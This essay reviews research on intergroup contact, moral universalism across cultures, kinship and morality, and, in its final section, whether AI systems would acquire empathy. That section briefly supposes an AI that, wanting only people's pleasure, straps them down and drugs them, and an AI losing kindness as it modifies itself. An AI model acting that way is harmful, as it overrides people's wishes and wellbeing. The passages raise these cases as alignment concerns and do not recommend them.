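Contact may also give people a shared identity, as in Brown's example, where red and blue pens turned boys and girls into Reds and Blues. But this could limit how far concern spreads. A Christian who warms to a Muslim because they now play for the same team has no new reason to care about Muslims who don't. An identity as broad as "Iraqi" would cover far more people, but two months of soccer may not be enough to create one. Reduced anxiety seems more likely to carry over to strangers, since someone who has stopped being nervous around one Muslim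 may relax with the next.

### Interdependence and Robbers Cave

Two groups are interdependent when each needs the other to get something it wants. Interdependence often comes with contact but could extend empathy without it, because a shopkeeper has a reason to want his customers to prosper even if he dislikes talking to them. Cikara and colleagues created online teams that never met, and working toward a shared bonus nearly closed the empathy gap between them.

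Muzafer Sherif ran the classic study of interdependence in 1954, at the last of his holiday camps, in Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. He and his colleagues brought 22 boys, about 11 years old, to the park in two groups and kept the groups apart for about a week. The boys named themselves the Eagles and the Rattlers. The staff then held a tournament with medals and pocketknives for the winners, and the groups were soon trading insults, burning each other's flags and raiding each other's cabins.

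Sherif first tried pleasant contact, such as shared meals and films, but the boys threw food at each other. He then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone. The camp's water supply failed, and both groups had to search for the fault. A truck meant to fetch food wouldn't start, so the boys pulled it together with their tug-of-war rope. After several days, the share of the Rattlers' friendship choices going to Eagles had risen from about 6% to 36%, and the Eagles' choices had shifted the same way. Most of the boys asked to ride home on one bus.

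The study had no comparison group that skipped the joint tasks, so hostility might have faded anyway after the tournament ended. The psychologist Michael Billig pointed out in 1976 that the camp contained three groups, because the staff had power over both sets of boys and set them against each other. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), Gina Perry used Sherif's archive and interviews with former campers to describe an earlier attempt that failed in 1953. That time the boys had made friends before the staff divided them. When the staff tried to provoke a feud by damaging the boys' belongings, the boys worked out who was responsible and refused to fight. Sherif called the study off and wrote little about it.

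The failed camp is evidence against the idea that competition is enough to make groups hostile. It also suggests that friendships formed beforehand can protect people when someone tries to turn them against each other, which fits Allport's contact hypothesis.

*Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) describes a better-controlled test that the economist Arkadev Ghosh ran in a factory in West Bengal. Ghosh randomly assigned Hindu workers to all-Hindu teams or to teams that included Muslims. Some jobs, such as those on an assembly line, required constant coordination, while others let people work more or less separately. Working with Muslims tended to improve Hindus' attitudes only in the jobs that required coordination, so being on the same team evidently wasn't enough, though mixed teams also produced less in those jobs.

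### Larger reviews and smaller effects

For years, researchers considered the benefits of contact settled. In *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006), Pettigrew and Tropp pooled 515 studies with more than 250,000 participants. In 94% of the samples, people who had more contact with an outgroup were less prejudiced against it. The average difference was equivalent to about 0.43 standard deviations. Pettigrew and Tropp concluded that the improvement in attitudes usually extends to the whole outgroup, and even to other outgroups people haven't met, and that Allport's conditions (equal status, common goals, cooperation and support from authorities) help but aren't essential.

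But 71% of these studies were surveys, and only 5% were experiments. People who dislike Muslims tend to avoid them, so a survey would find less prejudice among people with Muslim friends even if friendship changed nobody's mind.

Paluck, Green and Green (2019) found 27 studies that assigned contact at random and measured the results at least a day later. The average effect was still large, at 0.39 standard deviations, but larger studies tended to find smaller effects, which may mean that disappointing results went unpublished. In the three studies with preregistered analyses, the average was 0.016, which is practically zero. None of the 27 studies tested how contact with another race or ethnic group affects people over 25, although Allport's idea had become a popular argument for desegregating workplaces and housing as well as schools.

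Lowe's 2025 review is the strongest evidence so far on the average effect of contact. To avoid missing unpublished failures, Lowe tracked down the results of 41 preregistered experiments with 39,623 participants and counted only the outcomes the researchers had named beforehand as most important. Contact improved attitudes and behavior by an average of 0.08 standard deviations in the experiments that separated it from other influences. That is like raising the share of people who would invite an outsider to dinner from 50% to 54%. Programs that combined contact with something else, such as job training, had an average effect of 0.13 standard deviations.

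Meeting all of Allport's conditions did not produce larger effects on average. Norwegian soldiers who shared rooms with ethnic minority recruits for eight weeks met these conditions about as well as any group could. They came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but not to think that immigrants made Norway a better place to live. The conditions may still matter, because experiments that deliberately varied one of them tended to find that it helped. *Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard, 2026), a more recent pooled analysis, found that programs with common goals had smaller effects than others. That is only a correlation, and those programs may differ from the rest in other ways, such as the groups they bring together.

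Online contact had a larger effect than contact in person, by about 0.25 standard deviations. Six of the seven online experiments paired political opponents, mostly to exchange text messages. The effect may have been larger because people are less nervous when they can't see each other, but participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

Lowe also found that contact had a smaller effect on how people treated the outgroup in general than on outcomes that included the people they had met, in experiments that measured both. The difference was between 0.14 and 0.20 standard deviations, which is larger than the average effect of contact itself. Its exact size is uncertain because few experiments measured both outcomes.

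### Inside and outside the soccer league

In 2014, the armed group Islamic State (ISIS) drove about 100,000 Christians from their homes in northern Iraq. Many of them believed that their Muslim neighbors had helped ISIS. Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, reports an experiment with Christian amateur soccer teams in two cities where displaced people had settled. Mousa organized two-month leagues and randomly assigned each team three extra players, either all Muslim or all Christian. The Muslim players had also fled ISIS, so no Christian had to play alongside someone who might have collaborated with it.

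The table shows how much more likely Christians with Muslim teammates were to do each thing than Christians on all-Christian teams.

| Behavior | Setting | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Training with Muslims six months later | League | 49 percentage points |
| Voting to give a Muslim from another team a sportsmanship prize | League | 26 percentage points |
| Agreeing to join a mixed team next season | League | 13 percentage points |
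| Using a free restaurant voucher in mostly Muslim Mosul | Outside | None detectable |
| Attending a mixed neighborhood dinner | Outside | None detectable |
| Giving a dollar to a charity for both religions instead of a Christian one | Outside | None detectable |

The vote shows that goodwill spread a little beyond teammates, because the Muslim who received it had to play for another team. The training result is weaker evidence than it seems, since a team that already has Muslim players can keep training with Muslims just by staying together. Still, 15% of the mixed teams recruited Muslims from other teams or from the neighborhood.

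Contact may have had less effect on actions outside the league because they were harder. Visiting the restaurant meant a 40-minute drive to a city that ISIS had occupied, whereas voting took a few seconds. That can't explain the donations, because giving a dollar costs the same whichever charity receives it. But donations are an imperfect measure too, since a man may give to his church out of loyalty without caring any less about Muslims. The samples were also small, between 183 and 459 players depending on the outcome, so contact may have had modest benefits outside the league that Mousa couldn't detect.

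Most of the players' opinions did not change either. Christians with Muslim teammates were no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbors and no less likely to blame Muslims for what had happened to Christians. They did agree more that dividing Iraq into ethnic and religious groups is arbitrary, as one would expect if they had begun to think of themselves as Iraqis first. Players on mixed teams that reached the final also behaved better toward Muslim strangers, but Mousa had not planned that comparison in advance.

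### Cricket teams and computer classes

An earlier experiment by Lowe had similar results. He randomly assigned Indian men from different castes to cricket teams. When the men later picked players for another match, those whose teammates had all come from other castes chose about 50% more players from other castes. They also traded and made friends with other-caste men who had been on other teams. The effect spread further than in Mousa's study, but these men lived near each other, and Lowe doesn't think the results show a change toward other castes in general.

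In *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?*, Scacco and Warren (2018) studied young men in Kaduna, a Nigerian city where riots between Christians and Muslims have killed thousands of people. They picked 849 men at random from the city's poorest and most violent neighborhoods and offered 549 of them a free 16-week computer course. Some joined classes made up only of students of their own religion, and others joined mixed classes. Each student shared a laptop with the same partner throughout the course.

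The students got on well. In the final survey, 92% said they had been in touch with their partner since the course ended, and the answers were nearly the same in mixed and unmixed classes. But the most direct evidence here about empathy is discouraging. Students in mixed classes scored no higher than those in unmixed ones on any of four measures of empathy and perspective taking, and they were no less prejudiced against the other religion.

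Their behavior did differ. Each man repeatedly divided 100 naira (about 50 cents) between himself and another participant, whose first name revealed his religion. The table shows the average gift.

| Group | To own religion | To other religion |
|---|---|---|
| No course | 25.7 naira | 23.8 naira |
| Class of one religion | 31.6 naira | 26.2 naira |
| Mixed class | 29.9 naira | 28.3 naira |

The course made students in both mixed and unmixed classes more generous, perhaps because they felt lucky to have got a place. Students in unmixed classes gave most of the extra money to people of their own religion. Students in mixed classes favored their own religion less than those in unmixed classes did, but about as much as men who had taken no course. Scacco and Warren therefore suggest that mixed classes prevented a bias that bonding with one's own group would have created. Lowe looked for the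 same harm from ingroup contact in five experiments, including this one, and did not find it in general.

Men from mixed classes gave members of the other religion 19% more than men who took no course did, although the gap between what they gave their own religion and the other was almost the same. A Muslim who received money from a Christian would probably care more about the amount than about what the Christian gave other people. Part of the increase was kindness to people the men knew. When Scacco and Warren counted only gifts to strangers, the difference in bias between mixed and unmixed classes shrank and was no longer statistically clear, except among Christians.

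Scacco and Warren also tested moral restraint with a second game, in which a man could earn 10 naira for each 50-naira note of another participant's money that he destroyed. The men destroyed nearly half the notes. Those offered the free course destroyed about 10% fewer, whatever the owner's religion. There was little religious bias in the destruction to begin with, and only weak evidence that mixed classes reduced it. Being offered the course therefore did more to reduce this harm than being placed in a mixed class.

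### Why liking one outsider may not be enough

People can easily befriend a member of another group and stay prejudiced against the group by treating the friend as an exception. Psychologists disagree about how to prevent this. Some think people should forget about groups while they get to know each other, so that they stop using the categories. Others think the groups should stay obvious, because a Christian who thinks of his Muslim teammate only as a good goalkeeper learns nothing about Muslims.

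Another possibility is that people need to meet more outsiders rather than get to know one better. Lowe and his colleagues tested this by having Hindus work either with the same Muslim for six days or with a different Muslim each day. Working with one person created stronger ties, but only working with several changed what Hindus believed about Muslims in general. Even then, their behavior toward Muslims in general did not change.

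Involving whole communities may work better than training individuals. Grady, Wolfe and colleagues (2023), in *How contact can promote societal change amid conflict*, studied farmers and herders in Nigeria, who often fight over land and water. In ten communities, committees from both groups spent about $27,000 on projects such as wells, while the organizers held public meetings and helped leaders settle disputes. After 18 months, residents reported better attitudes and more security than people in five comparison communities, and herders were more likely to visit the farmers' markets. Most residents had taken no direct part, so the benefits seem to have reached people who had not made friends in the other group. With only 15 communities and so many activities at once, it is impossible to tell how much of this was due to contact, especially since the wells and markets also gave each group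 something to lose if fighting resumed.

### When one side no longer needs the other

If people are kind to outsiders because they need them, the kindness may end when the need does. Few experiments test this directly, but some have made one side less useful to the other or turned partners into opponents.

In an experiment in Mexico that Lowe describes, supporters of rival parties spent ten minutes answering trivia questions together for a reward. Some pairs heard that both people's answers would count, and others that only one person's would. Both groups were more tolerant of the other party immediately afterward, but the improvement lasted only when both people's answers had counted. The inequality in a ten-minute trivia game is very mild, so the result is weak evidence about relations between masters and servants. Still, it suggests that people can enjoy someone's company and soon lose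 the tolerance they gained from it if that person contributed nothing they needed.

Contact may do harm when groups compete. In the cricket leagues, Lowe also varied which teams played each other. Having teammates from other castes improved men's behavior toward those castes, while having opponents from them seemed to make it slightly worse, although the estimates were imprecise. Competition within a team was less of a problem, since mixed teams had similar benefits whether Lowe paid them for their joint results or paid each man for his own performance.

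Contact sometimes backfires among the more powerful group even when conditions are good. Lebanese and Syrian teenagers in Lebanon took a 12-week support program in mixed or separate classes. Those in mixed classes were less prejudiced afterward but five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture, and the Lebanese accounted for the drop. At a youth camp in India, boys with more teammates of the other religion were less willing to play with a stranger from it, and the Hindu majority accounted for the result. Majority members may have lost interest because they can more easily do without the minority, or they may have felt that they had already had enough contact.

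The medieval Church forbade Christians to lend money at interest, so many German towns depended on Jewish lenders. After the Reformation, Protestants increasingly allowed such lending among themselves, while Catholic areas kept the ban. The economists Sascha Becker and Luigi Pascali reported in 2019 that persecution of Jews and anti-Jewish publications then became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones. Martin Luther's hatred of Jews could account for some of this. But the change was greater in cities where Jews were already established as moneylenders, which fits the idea that they lost protection when their neighbors stopped needing their loans and began competing with them.

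## Cultural differences in how far moral concern reaches

Jews seem to have lost some of their protection when German towns changed their rules on moneylending. If institutions like these shape how much people care about outsiders, favoritism toward one's own group should vary with a society's institutions, whereas if that favoritism is a constant of human nature, it should be about equally strong everywhere. For a long time researchers could not tell which was true because most of their evidence came from rich Western countries or small samples elsewhere.

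### Measuring moral universalism

The economist Benjamin Enke and his co-authors measure moral universalism by asking people to divide money between two others. Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann used the method in the United States (*Moral Universalism*, 2019), and Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden used it in 60 countries (*Universalism*, 2025). In the global version, an interviewer asks people to imagine giving away $1,000, or a comparable sum in their own currency, by dividing it between someone close to them and a random stranger from their country who has the same standard of living. Each person answers two of five such questions, in which the closer recipient is a relative, a friend, a neighbor, someone of the same religion, or someone of the same ethnicity. In a final question, they divide the money between a stranger from their own country and one from anywhere in the world.

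The score is the percentage that goes to the more distant person. Suppose a Mexican woman gives $700 to a relative and $300 to a stranger, then $600 to a fellow Catholic and $400 to a stranger. Her domestic score is 35, the average of 30 and 40. If she then gives $550 to a Mexican and $450 to a foreigner, her foreign score is 45 and her overall score is 40, the average of 35 and 45. Someone who always splits the money equally scores 50, and someone who always gives the distant person nothing scores 0.

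If extra money loses its value at the rate economists usually assume, the woman's first choice implies that she weights her relative's welfare about 2.3 times as heavily as the stranger's (700 divided by 300). But the score measures only this ratio, not how much she cares about either of them. A very generous person and a very selfish one can both score 50, because neither is allowed to keep any of the money.

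The money is also imaginary, though in American tests people's answers were strongly correlated with their choices about real money. Worldwide, people who scored 50 were about 6 percentage points more likely than people who scored 0 to say they had helped a stranger in the past month. The difference is modest, but helping a stranger also depends on how generous people are overall and how often they meet someone in need.

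### What the global survey found

In late 2020 and early 2021, Gallup asked 63,788 people in 60 countries, mostly by telephone, to divide money between a closer person and a more distant one. On average, people gave about 63% to the closer person. The more distant person's average share was below half in every country, and in 55 countries people favored relatives more than any other group. The direction of the bias therefore looks close to universal.

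Its strength varied by country, with average scores ranging from about 26 in China, India and Israel to 46 in Ethiopia. But scores varied more within countries than between them, and country explained only 8.4% of the variation. About a quarter of respondents split the money evenly overall, while 6% always gave everything to the closer person. Some of the variation within countries is noise, because three answers measure a person's values only roughly.

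Rich Western countries were less universalist than many researchers had expected. Germany and France were in the lowest third of the ranking. The United States and Norway scored higher, but still below Iraq, Nigeria and Zambia. Richer countries were slightly less universalist on average, entirely because of how people divided money within their own country.

The comparison with foreigners is harder to interpret. In *How to properly measure moral universalism*, Boyer Kassem and Duchene object to the earlier American version of the question. A dollar buys more in a poor country, so an American who wants both recipients to benefit equally might give the American more. By the same reasoning, a Ugandan might give the foreigner more. This difference in prices could hide some universalism in rich countries, but it can't explain the results when both recipients live in the same country.

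Women and younger people were a little more universalist than men and older people, by about two points each. College graduates were more universalist than others in rich Western countries but tended to be less so in poorer ones. This is some evidence against the view that education widens people's sympathies wherever it spreads, which Pinker holds about literacy.

In more universalist countries, people's trust in strangers, foreigners and people of other religions was also closer to their trust in family and neighbors. Kirkland and colleagues (2022) used a different measure of how many beings people include in their moral circle and found that perceived inequality was associated with narrower circles. Low trust helped explain this link. Actual income inequality was unrelated to the size of the circle.

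Cappelen and colleagues also found signs that democracy makes people more universalist. They compared age groups that had lived under democracy for different lengths of time, and immigrants from more and less democratic countries. In both comparisons, more experience of democracy went with higher scores, although the effect was small. The result also depends on a correction to the data. Some respondents gave most or all of the money to the more distant person, but were less likely than others to have helped a stranger. The researchers concluded that many of them had confused the two recipients, and reversed the answers of 6.8% of respondents. The correction is reasonable, but without it the estimated effect of democracy is no longer statistically significant.

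### Ideology and the heat map

People in the same country can also disagree about how far concern should reach. Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) compared liberals and conservatives, mostly in the United States, in the seven studies of *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*. Among about 13,000 visitors to a research website, conservatives valued national security more than liberals did (a correlation of 0.46) and ideals such as world peace and equality less (−0.41). Conservatives also reported more love for their families and less for their friends, but those correlations were negligible (under 0.07).

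The study is famous for a pair of heat maps based on only 64 liberals and 36 conservatives. Participants saw 16 rings, with immediate family at the center, all people on all continents in the ninth, plants in the fourteenth and everything in existence in the last. Conservatives mostly clicked near the center and liberals farther out. According to *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* (Dolan, 2026), right-wing commentators and the US Department of Homeland Security have used the maps to claim that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their own families.

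The maps show how far participants' moral concern extended. *moral circles* (2024), an independent reanalysis, reproduces the instructions, which told participants that the ring they chose included all the rings inside it. A liberal who clicked on the fourteenth ring was saying that her concern extended as far as trees, not that she preferred trees to her children. The published caption is misleading because it says the maps show the "highest moral allocation," which describes a separate task.

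In that task, participants divided 100 "moral units" among the 16 categories, and liberals gave a smaller share to humans than conservatives did. But with a fixed total, giving more to animals means giving less to people, so Waytz and colleagues let another 263 people hand out as many units as they liked. Liberals still gave a slightly larger proportion to nonhumans, but liberals and conservatives did not differ detectably in how much they gave to humans. The amounts mean little, since participants' totals ranged from 10 units to a number with 54 digits.

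Kyle Fiore Law and three co-authors tested the popular reading in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (2026). They used a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans, four earlier online samples and a new sample of 899 people. When people could rate each target separately, those who cared more about distant beings did not care less about family and friends. When the new participants had to divide 100 points among targets, liberals gave slightly less to those close to them than conservatives did, but both groups still put those close to them first. Dolan reports that ideology often explained only 1 to 3% of the variation in concern for distant targets.

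In the global survey, universalists tended to favor redistribution, immigration and aid to the foreign poor. But these links were about twice as strong in rich Western countries as in other rich countries, and mostly weak or absent in poorer ones.

### From marriage rules to the treatment of strangers

Kinship may explain some of the differences between societies. The most ambitious version of this idea is in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (2019), by the economist Jonathan Schulz, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and their co-authors. Their account begins with early farming. Farmers had to defend land and organize work, which favored large, close-knit groups of relatives. Marriage between cousins helped hold these groups together. If a man's daughter married his brother's son, her children and her labor stayed within the clan.

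People who grow up in a clan depend on it for work, protection and their reputation. They learn to be loyal to relatives and obey elders, and have less reason to deal fairly with people they will never meet again.

From late antiquity onward, the branch of Christianity that became the Roman Catholic Church broke up these kin groups in Europe. It banned marriage between increasingly distant relatives, and early in the second millennium the ban reached sixth cousins, who share an ancestor seven generations back. It also opposed polygamy, arranged marriage and legal adoption, and often required newlyweds to set up their own household. Families could no longer keep marrying among themselves, and some lineages died out because they had no legitimate heir.

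By 1500, and earlier in some regions, much of Europe's population lived in small, fairly independent households. People without a clan had to rely on strangers as business partners and employers and for help in emergencies. According to the theory, they came to value fairness and trust toward people in general, and taught these values to their children. The Nuer custom of marrying outside the village works partly the same way, but the Nuer kept their strong kinship groups.

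Schulz and colleagues tested the theory by comparing countries, regions within European countries, and children of immigrants living in the same country. Countries that had spent longer under the medieval Western Church scored higher on a scale of individualism and fairness toward strangers (a correlation of 0.63). The scale included unpaid parking tickets among United Nations diplomats, blood donations, and whether people would lie in court for a friend whose reckless driving had killed a pedestrian. Time under the Eastern Church, which never banned cousin marriage as broadly, had a much weaker correlation with the scale. This suggests that marriage rules mattered, not just Christian belief, though fewer countries had been under the Eastern Church.

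In *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems*, Enke (2017) measured how tight kinship was without relying on the Church, by scoring societies on six customs recorded before industrialization: extended families, living with one spouse's relatives after marriage, cousin marriage, polygamy, tracing descent through only one parent's line, and clans with their own territory. Societies with tighter kinship trusted neighbors more and strangers less, and put more weight on loyalty relative to universal rights. They also relied more on shame and revenge, while societies with looser kinship relied more on guilt and on bystanders willing to punish wrongs done to others.

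### Doubts about causes and data

Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove the Church's rules changed how people think, because marriage rules were not assigned to societies at random. Communities that were already becoming less clannish may have accepted the Church's rules more readily. Enke claims only that kinship and morality developed together. Comparing the children of immigrants removes differences between the countries where they now live, but their parents also brought other influences besides marriage customs.

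Some of the data are also limited. Enke's information on kinship comes from ethnographers' descriptions, which date on average from 1898. For 253 ethnic groups with no record of whether cousins could marry, he estimated this from their words for cousins, although his main results hold without the cousin-marriage data. Some of the experiments Schulz and colleagues use cover only 15 or 16 countries.

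The global survey is a more direct test because participants said how they would treat strangers, so this did not have to be inferred from trust or parking tickets. The table shows how features of a country correlate with its average universalism.

| Feature of the country | Correlation | Correlation after adjusting for income |
|---|---|---|
| Tight kinship among ancestors | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.42 |
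| Cousin marriage today | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| Share of Christians | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Irrigation among ancestors | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| Democracy | 0.22 (not significant) | 0.42 |

All the correlations have the expected sign, but the one for Enke's own measure of kinship is weak until the researchers compare countries with similar incomes. That adjustment can mislead if loose kinship helped make some countries rich. The irrigation result suggests another explanation, that farmers who had to build and maintain canals with their neighbors learned to put the local group first.

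The kinship theory may also explain trust better than concern, since people can avoid dealing with strangers they distrust without caring less about them. The theory treats the West as exceptional, which fits poorly with the high scores of Ethiopia, Nigeria and Zambia. Institutions probably affect how strongly people favor their own, but the preference appeared in every country surveyed, and favoritism toward compatriots in cooperation games was about equally strong across countries.

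### In defense of communal morality

People with low universalism scores may still care deeply about others. A woman who gives $900 to her sister and $100 to a stranger may be acting on a duty, perhaps because her sister raised her or would take her in if she lost her job. Enke found that people from tight-kinship backgrounds attached more importance to helping and caring for those close to them. A score based only on how evenly people divide their help leaves this out.

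Many people who favor insiders think they are doing the right thing. Cappelen and colleagues asked half of their respondents to divide the money in the way they thought was morally right. This half gave the closer person only 0.6 percentage points less than the other half did. Telling some respondents that both recipients were equally good people also made no clear difference, so a belief that strangers are worse people doesn't seem to explain the favoritism.

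The philosopher John Rawls argued that cooperating under fair institutions gives citizens duties to each other that they don't have to foreigners. A similar argument applies to families and villages whose members have relied on each other for years. The economist Jonathan Beauchamp, one of Schulz's co-authors, denies that looser kinship is better. *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019) quotes him as saying "There are trade-offs," and mentions the financial safety net that a close family provides.

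In the United States, Enke and colleagues found that universalists gave less money to local causes and more to global ones. A town with many universalists might also have trouble finding volunteers for local needs, such as driving old people to the doctor. Universalists in the study also had fewer friends and reported being lonelier. Universalism may not be the cause, since people with few close ties may have fewer reasons to favor anyone.

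A universalist can reply that strangers have families too, and that people with poor or powerless relatives do badly when everyone looks after their own. Graham and colleagues (2017) suggest that most people believe both that they should care more for those close to them and that they should extend concern as far as they can.

Loyalty to kin and community, like loyalty to one's own species, is a better reason to give insiders extra help than to harm outsiders. Enke found that people in countries with tighter kinship cheated more in an experiment where the victim was an outsider, although little was at stake. Lying in court to protect a friend whose reckless driving killed a pedestrian is more serious, and the friendship gives the pedestrian's family no reason to accept the lie.

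## Whether an AI would acquire human-like empathy

Upbringing and institutions can change whom people care about, but they work on brains that already respond to other people's feelings. An AI may start without any such response. Researchers disagree about whether it would acquire something like empathy, largely because they disagree about where human empathy comes from.

Nobody knows whether an AI can feel anything, so the dispute is mostly about function. An AI would have something like empathy if another's pain affected it roughly as harm to itself does, and something like empathic concern if it then tried to relieve that pain. Perspective taking is less controversial, because any system that has to predict people will do better if it can work out what they think and feel. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) describes artificial agents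 that infer what others want and give it a weight set separately by a single number. If that number were zero, an agent would presumably understand others without caring about them, as a skilled torturer does with his prisoner.

### Empathy by default

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that empathy begins as a learning error. A girl who burns her hand on a stove feels pain, but she can't try every situation to learn which ones hurt. Her brain therefore learns to predict how good or bad a situation will be, even if she has never been in it. Millidge calls this predictor a learned reward model. It draws on her brain's general picture of the world, which saves space by using much the same concept for her own burned hand and anyone else's. When her brother burns his hand, the situation looks so similar that her brain makes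 the same prediction, and his burn seems bad to her too.

This would explain why people empathize more with their own group and with closely related species, and why empathy seems common among mammals. Rats, for example, will give up food if pulling the lever for it shocks another rat. Millidge thinks evolution and learning then adjust this basic response, often weakening it. He cites a study of Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents whose brains at first responded to the suffering of both groups, then reduced the response to the other side's suffering.

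If Millidge is right, an AI with a learned reward model could come to care about people without anyone intending it. The strength of its concern would depend on how similarly it represented human experiences and its own. Training on human writing might make those representations more alike, while lacking a body and running in a data center might make them less alike. Millidge doesn't think this concern would be enough to make an AI safe, but he hopes developers could build on it.

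Some researchers have tried to build empathy into AI deliberately. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, designed an agent that applies what it learns about its own rewards to other agents' situations, so that it avoids hurting them. Another method trains a language model to represent itself and others more similarly. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) objects that this method rests mostly on intuition and works only if researchers can correctly identify those representations.

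### Tofu and feta

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the error would soon disappear. His example in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) is a child who loves tofu and sees feta for the first time. She may expect to like it because it looks similar, but one bite teaches her the difference. The same should happen when she sees someone else eat tofu. If her brain predicts a pleasant taste and she tastes nothing, it will correct the prediction.

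Byrnes accepts that a baby might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get a hug, and that thoughts about one's own happiness and a friend's continue to share some concepts. But he denies that this overlap could motivate anyone for long, let alone lead people to endure torture for others, as some do.

Byrnes first raised the objection in comments on the 2023 essay, and Millidge replied that people do lose some empathy with experience. He suggested that where empathy lasts, another process may check whether the sufferer is a friend or an enemy and supply a real reward or penalty. Millidge concedes a lot here, because lasting empathy would then need a separate mechanism.

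Another commenter suggested that no special machinery is necessary if other people's happiness predicts one's own, as when a happy parent is more likely to feed a child. Byrnes answered that people drop childhood lessons when their situation changes. As a boy he learned that he must not drive, but he started driving without a second thought once he was old enough. By the same logic, people would stop caring about their parents' happiness once they could support themselves.

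Byrnes has the better argument about minds that keep learning from their own experience. That argument is less decisive for an AI whose training ends before it has many chances to correct the error.

### Byrnes's model of sympathy

Byrnes proposes his own mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and develops it in *Social drives 1* (2025). Nobody has located the hypothesized circuit in the brain, and Byrnes calls this part of his theory speculative and "oversimplified at best."

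Suppose a woman sees a coworker fall down the stairs. In Byrnes's account, inborn detectors in her brain respond to his face, voice or way of moving, and signal that she is thinking about another person. This signal briefly turns her attention away from her own body, so any feeling her brain represents at that moment is probably the one she attributes to him. Learned associations let the same thing happen if she only hears about the fall.

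The coworker's pain is unpleasant for her if her brain classes him as a friend, but she feels schadenfreude if it classes him as an enemy. Her reaction is also stronger if the person seems important to her, so she might react more to her boss's fall than to a neighbor's.

This avoids the tofu problem because her brain predicts that a friend's pain will be unpleasant for her, and it is, so there is no error to correct. Byrnes calls the friendly version "Sympathy Reward." It is closer to empathic concern than to empathy, since she doesn't need to feel the same pain as her friend.

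Byrnes lists five ways in which sympathy can fail to start or can be weaker than it should be:

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Not thinking about the person | A shopper never wonders who sewed his shirt |
| Not seeing a person | A surgeon sees only a damaged knee |
| Seeing an enemy | A soccer fan enjoys a rival's injury |
| Seeing someone unimportant | A manager barely notices that the cleaner is crying |
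| Thinking the person is fine | A slaveholder believes his slaves are content |

Sympathizing with a suffering person is unpleasant, so people also have a motive to bring about these failures, which would explain the avoidance that Zaki describes. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why people don't always look away. Part of his answer is that people like to imagine others admiring their compassion.

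A commenter on *Social drives 1* doubts that the friend-or-enemy setting is that simple. In a survey in Afghanistan, 65% of respondents said they would save a surrendering enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them, and 63% said they would help a wounded one. If people simply enjoyed their enemies' suffering, those figures should be lower. But the respondents may have been thinking of religious duty or the rules of war, which can restrain people who feel no sympathy.

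On this account, an AI would have sympathy only if someone built it in. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers how to do this in a future AI that learns the way a brain does. He would copy the human drives for sympathy and approval but leave out those that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights. Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because an AI that only wanted people to feel good might strap them to tables and give them heroin. The desire for approval could counteract this by leading the AI to take pride in being honest and respecting people's wishes.

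### Kindness as an accident of primate brains

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI would become kind by default, but they give a different history of human kindness. In their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that early humans needed to predict who would help them and who would betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each person could use their own, similar brain as a template. Evolution gave them a way to pretend to be someone else that was not completely separate from their own feelings, which is why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on his toe.

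An AI can't learn about people by imagining itself in their place, because it doesn't start out with a human-like brain. It has no toes and no pain signals, so it can't learn that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own. Developers train it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the system to improve its results, and it has to build a model of people from scratch, as something unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a robot arm, which works without the blood a human arm needs.

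Yudkowsky and Soares think other intelligent species might lack general kindness. Aliens who could calculate exactly how closely they were related might help only their kin. They would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders, and they think kindness is even less likely to appear spontaneously in an AI. In *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they add that an AI that started out somewhat kind might lose its kindness as it became smarter and changed itself.

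Byrnes's objection to Millidge also applies to this history. If wincing is only a side effect of imagining someone else's pain, the brain should learn that no pain follows, and the wincing should stop. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the real history is probably more complicated. But their main point still holds, because a dedicated drive for sympathy would also be a product of human evolution, and there is no reason to expect an AI to share it.

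The best reply is that language models start from an enormous amount of human writing. They could model themselves on what they learn about people, even if they don't understand people by comparison with themselves.

### Learning to care from human text

A language model first learns to predict text, including what angry, grieving or kind people will write next. Developers then train it to play one character, usually a helpful assistant. On this view, an AI can acquire caring behavior without an inborn drive, because human writing contains many caring characters and further training can select and strengthen one of them.

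People rate the resulting replies as highly empathetic. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) treats it as an open question whether those replies rest on an internal representation of the user's emotions or only on familiar phrases. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found evidence of more than familiar phrases. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model from the AI company Anthropic, write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then identified the pattern of activity inside the model that went with each emotion.

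The patterns responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In messages about taking Tylenol for back pain, for example, raising only the dose from safe to dangerous changed which emotion patterns were active. The researchers also tested 12 messages from users, including one whose dog had died and one who had just lost credit for months of work. In every case, the pattern for "loving" was active just before the model replied.

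Strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model considered an activity made the model more likely to choose it, and strengthening the "hostile" pattern made the model less likely to choose it. Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" and say they don't imply that the model feels anything.

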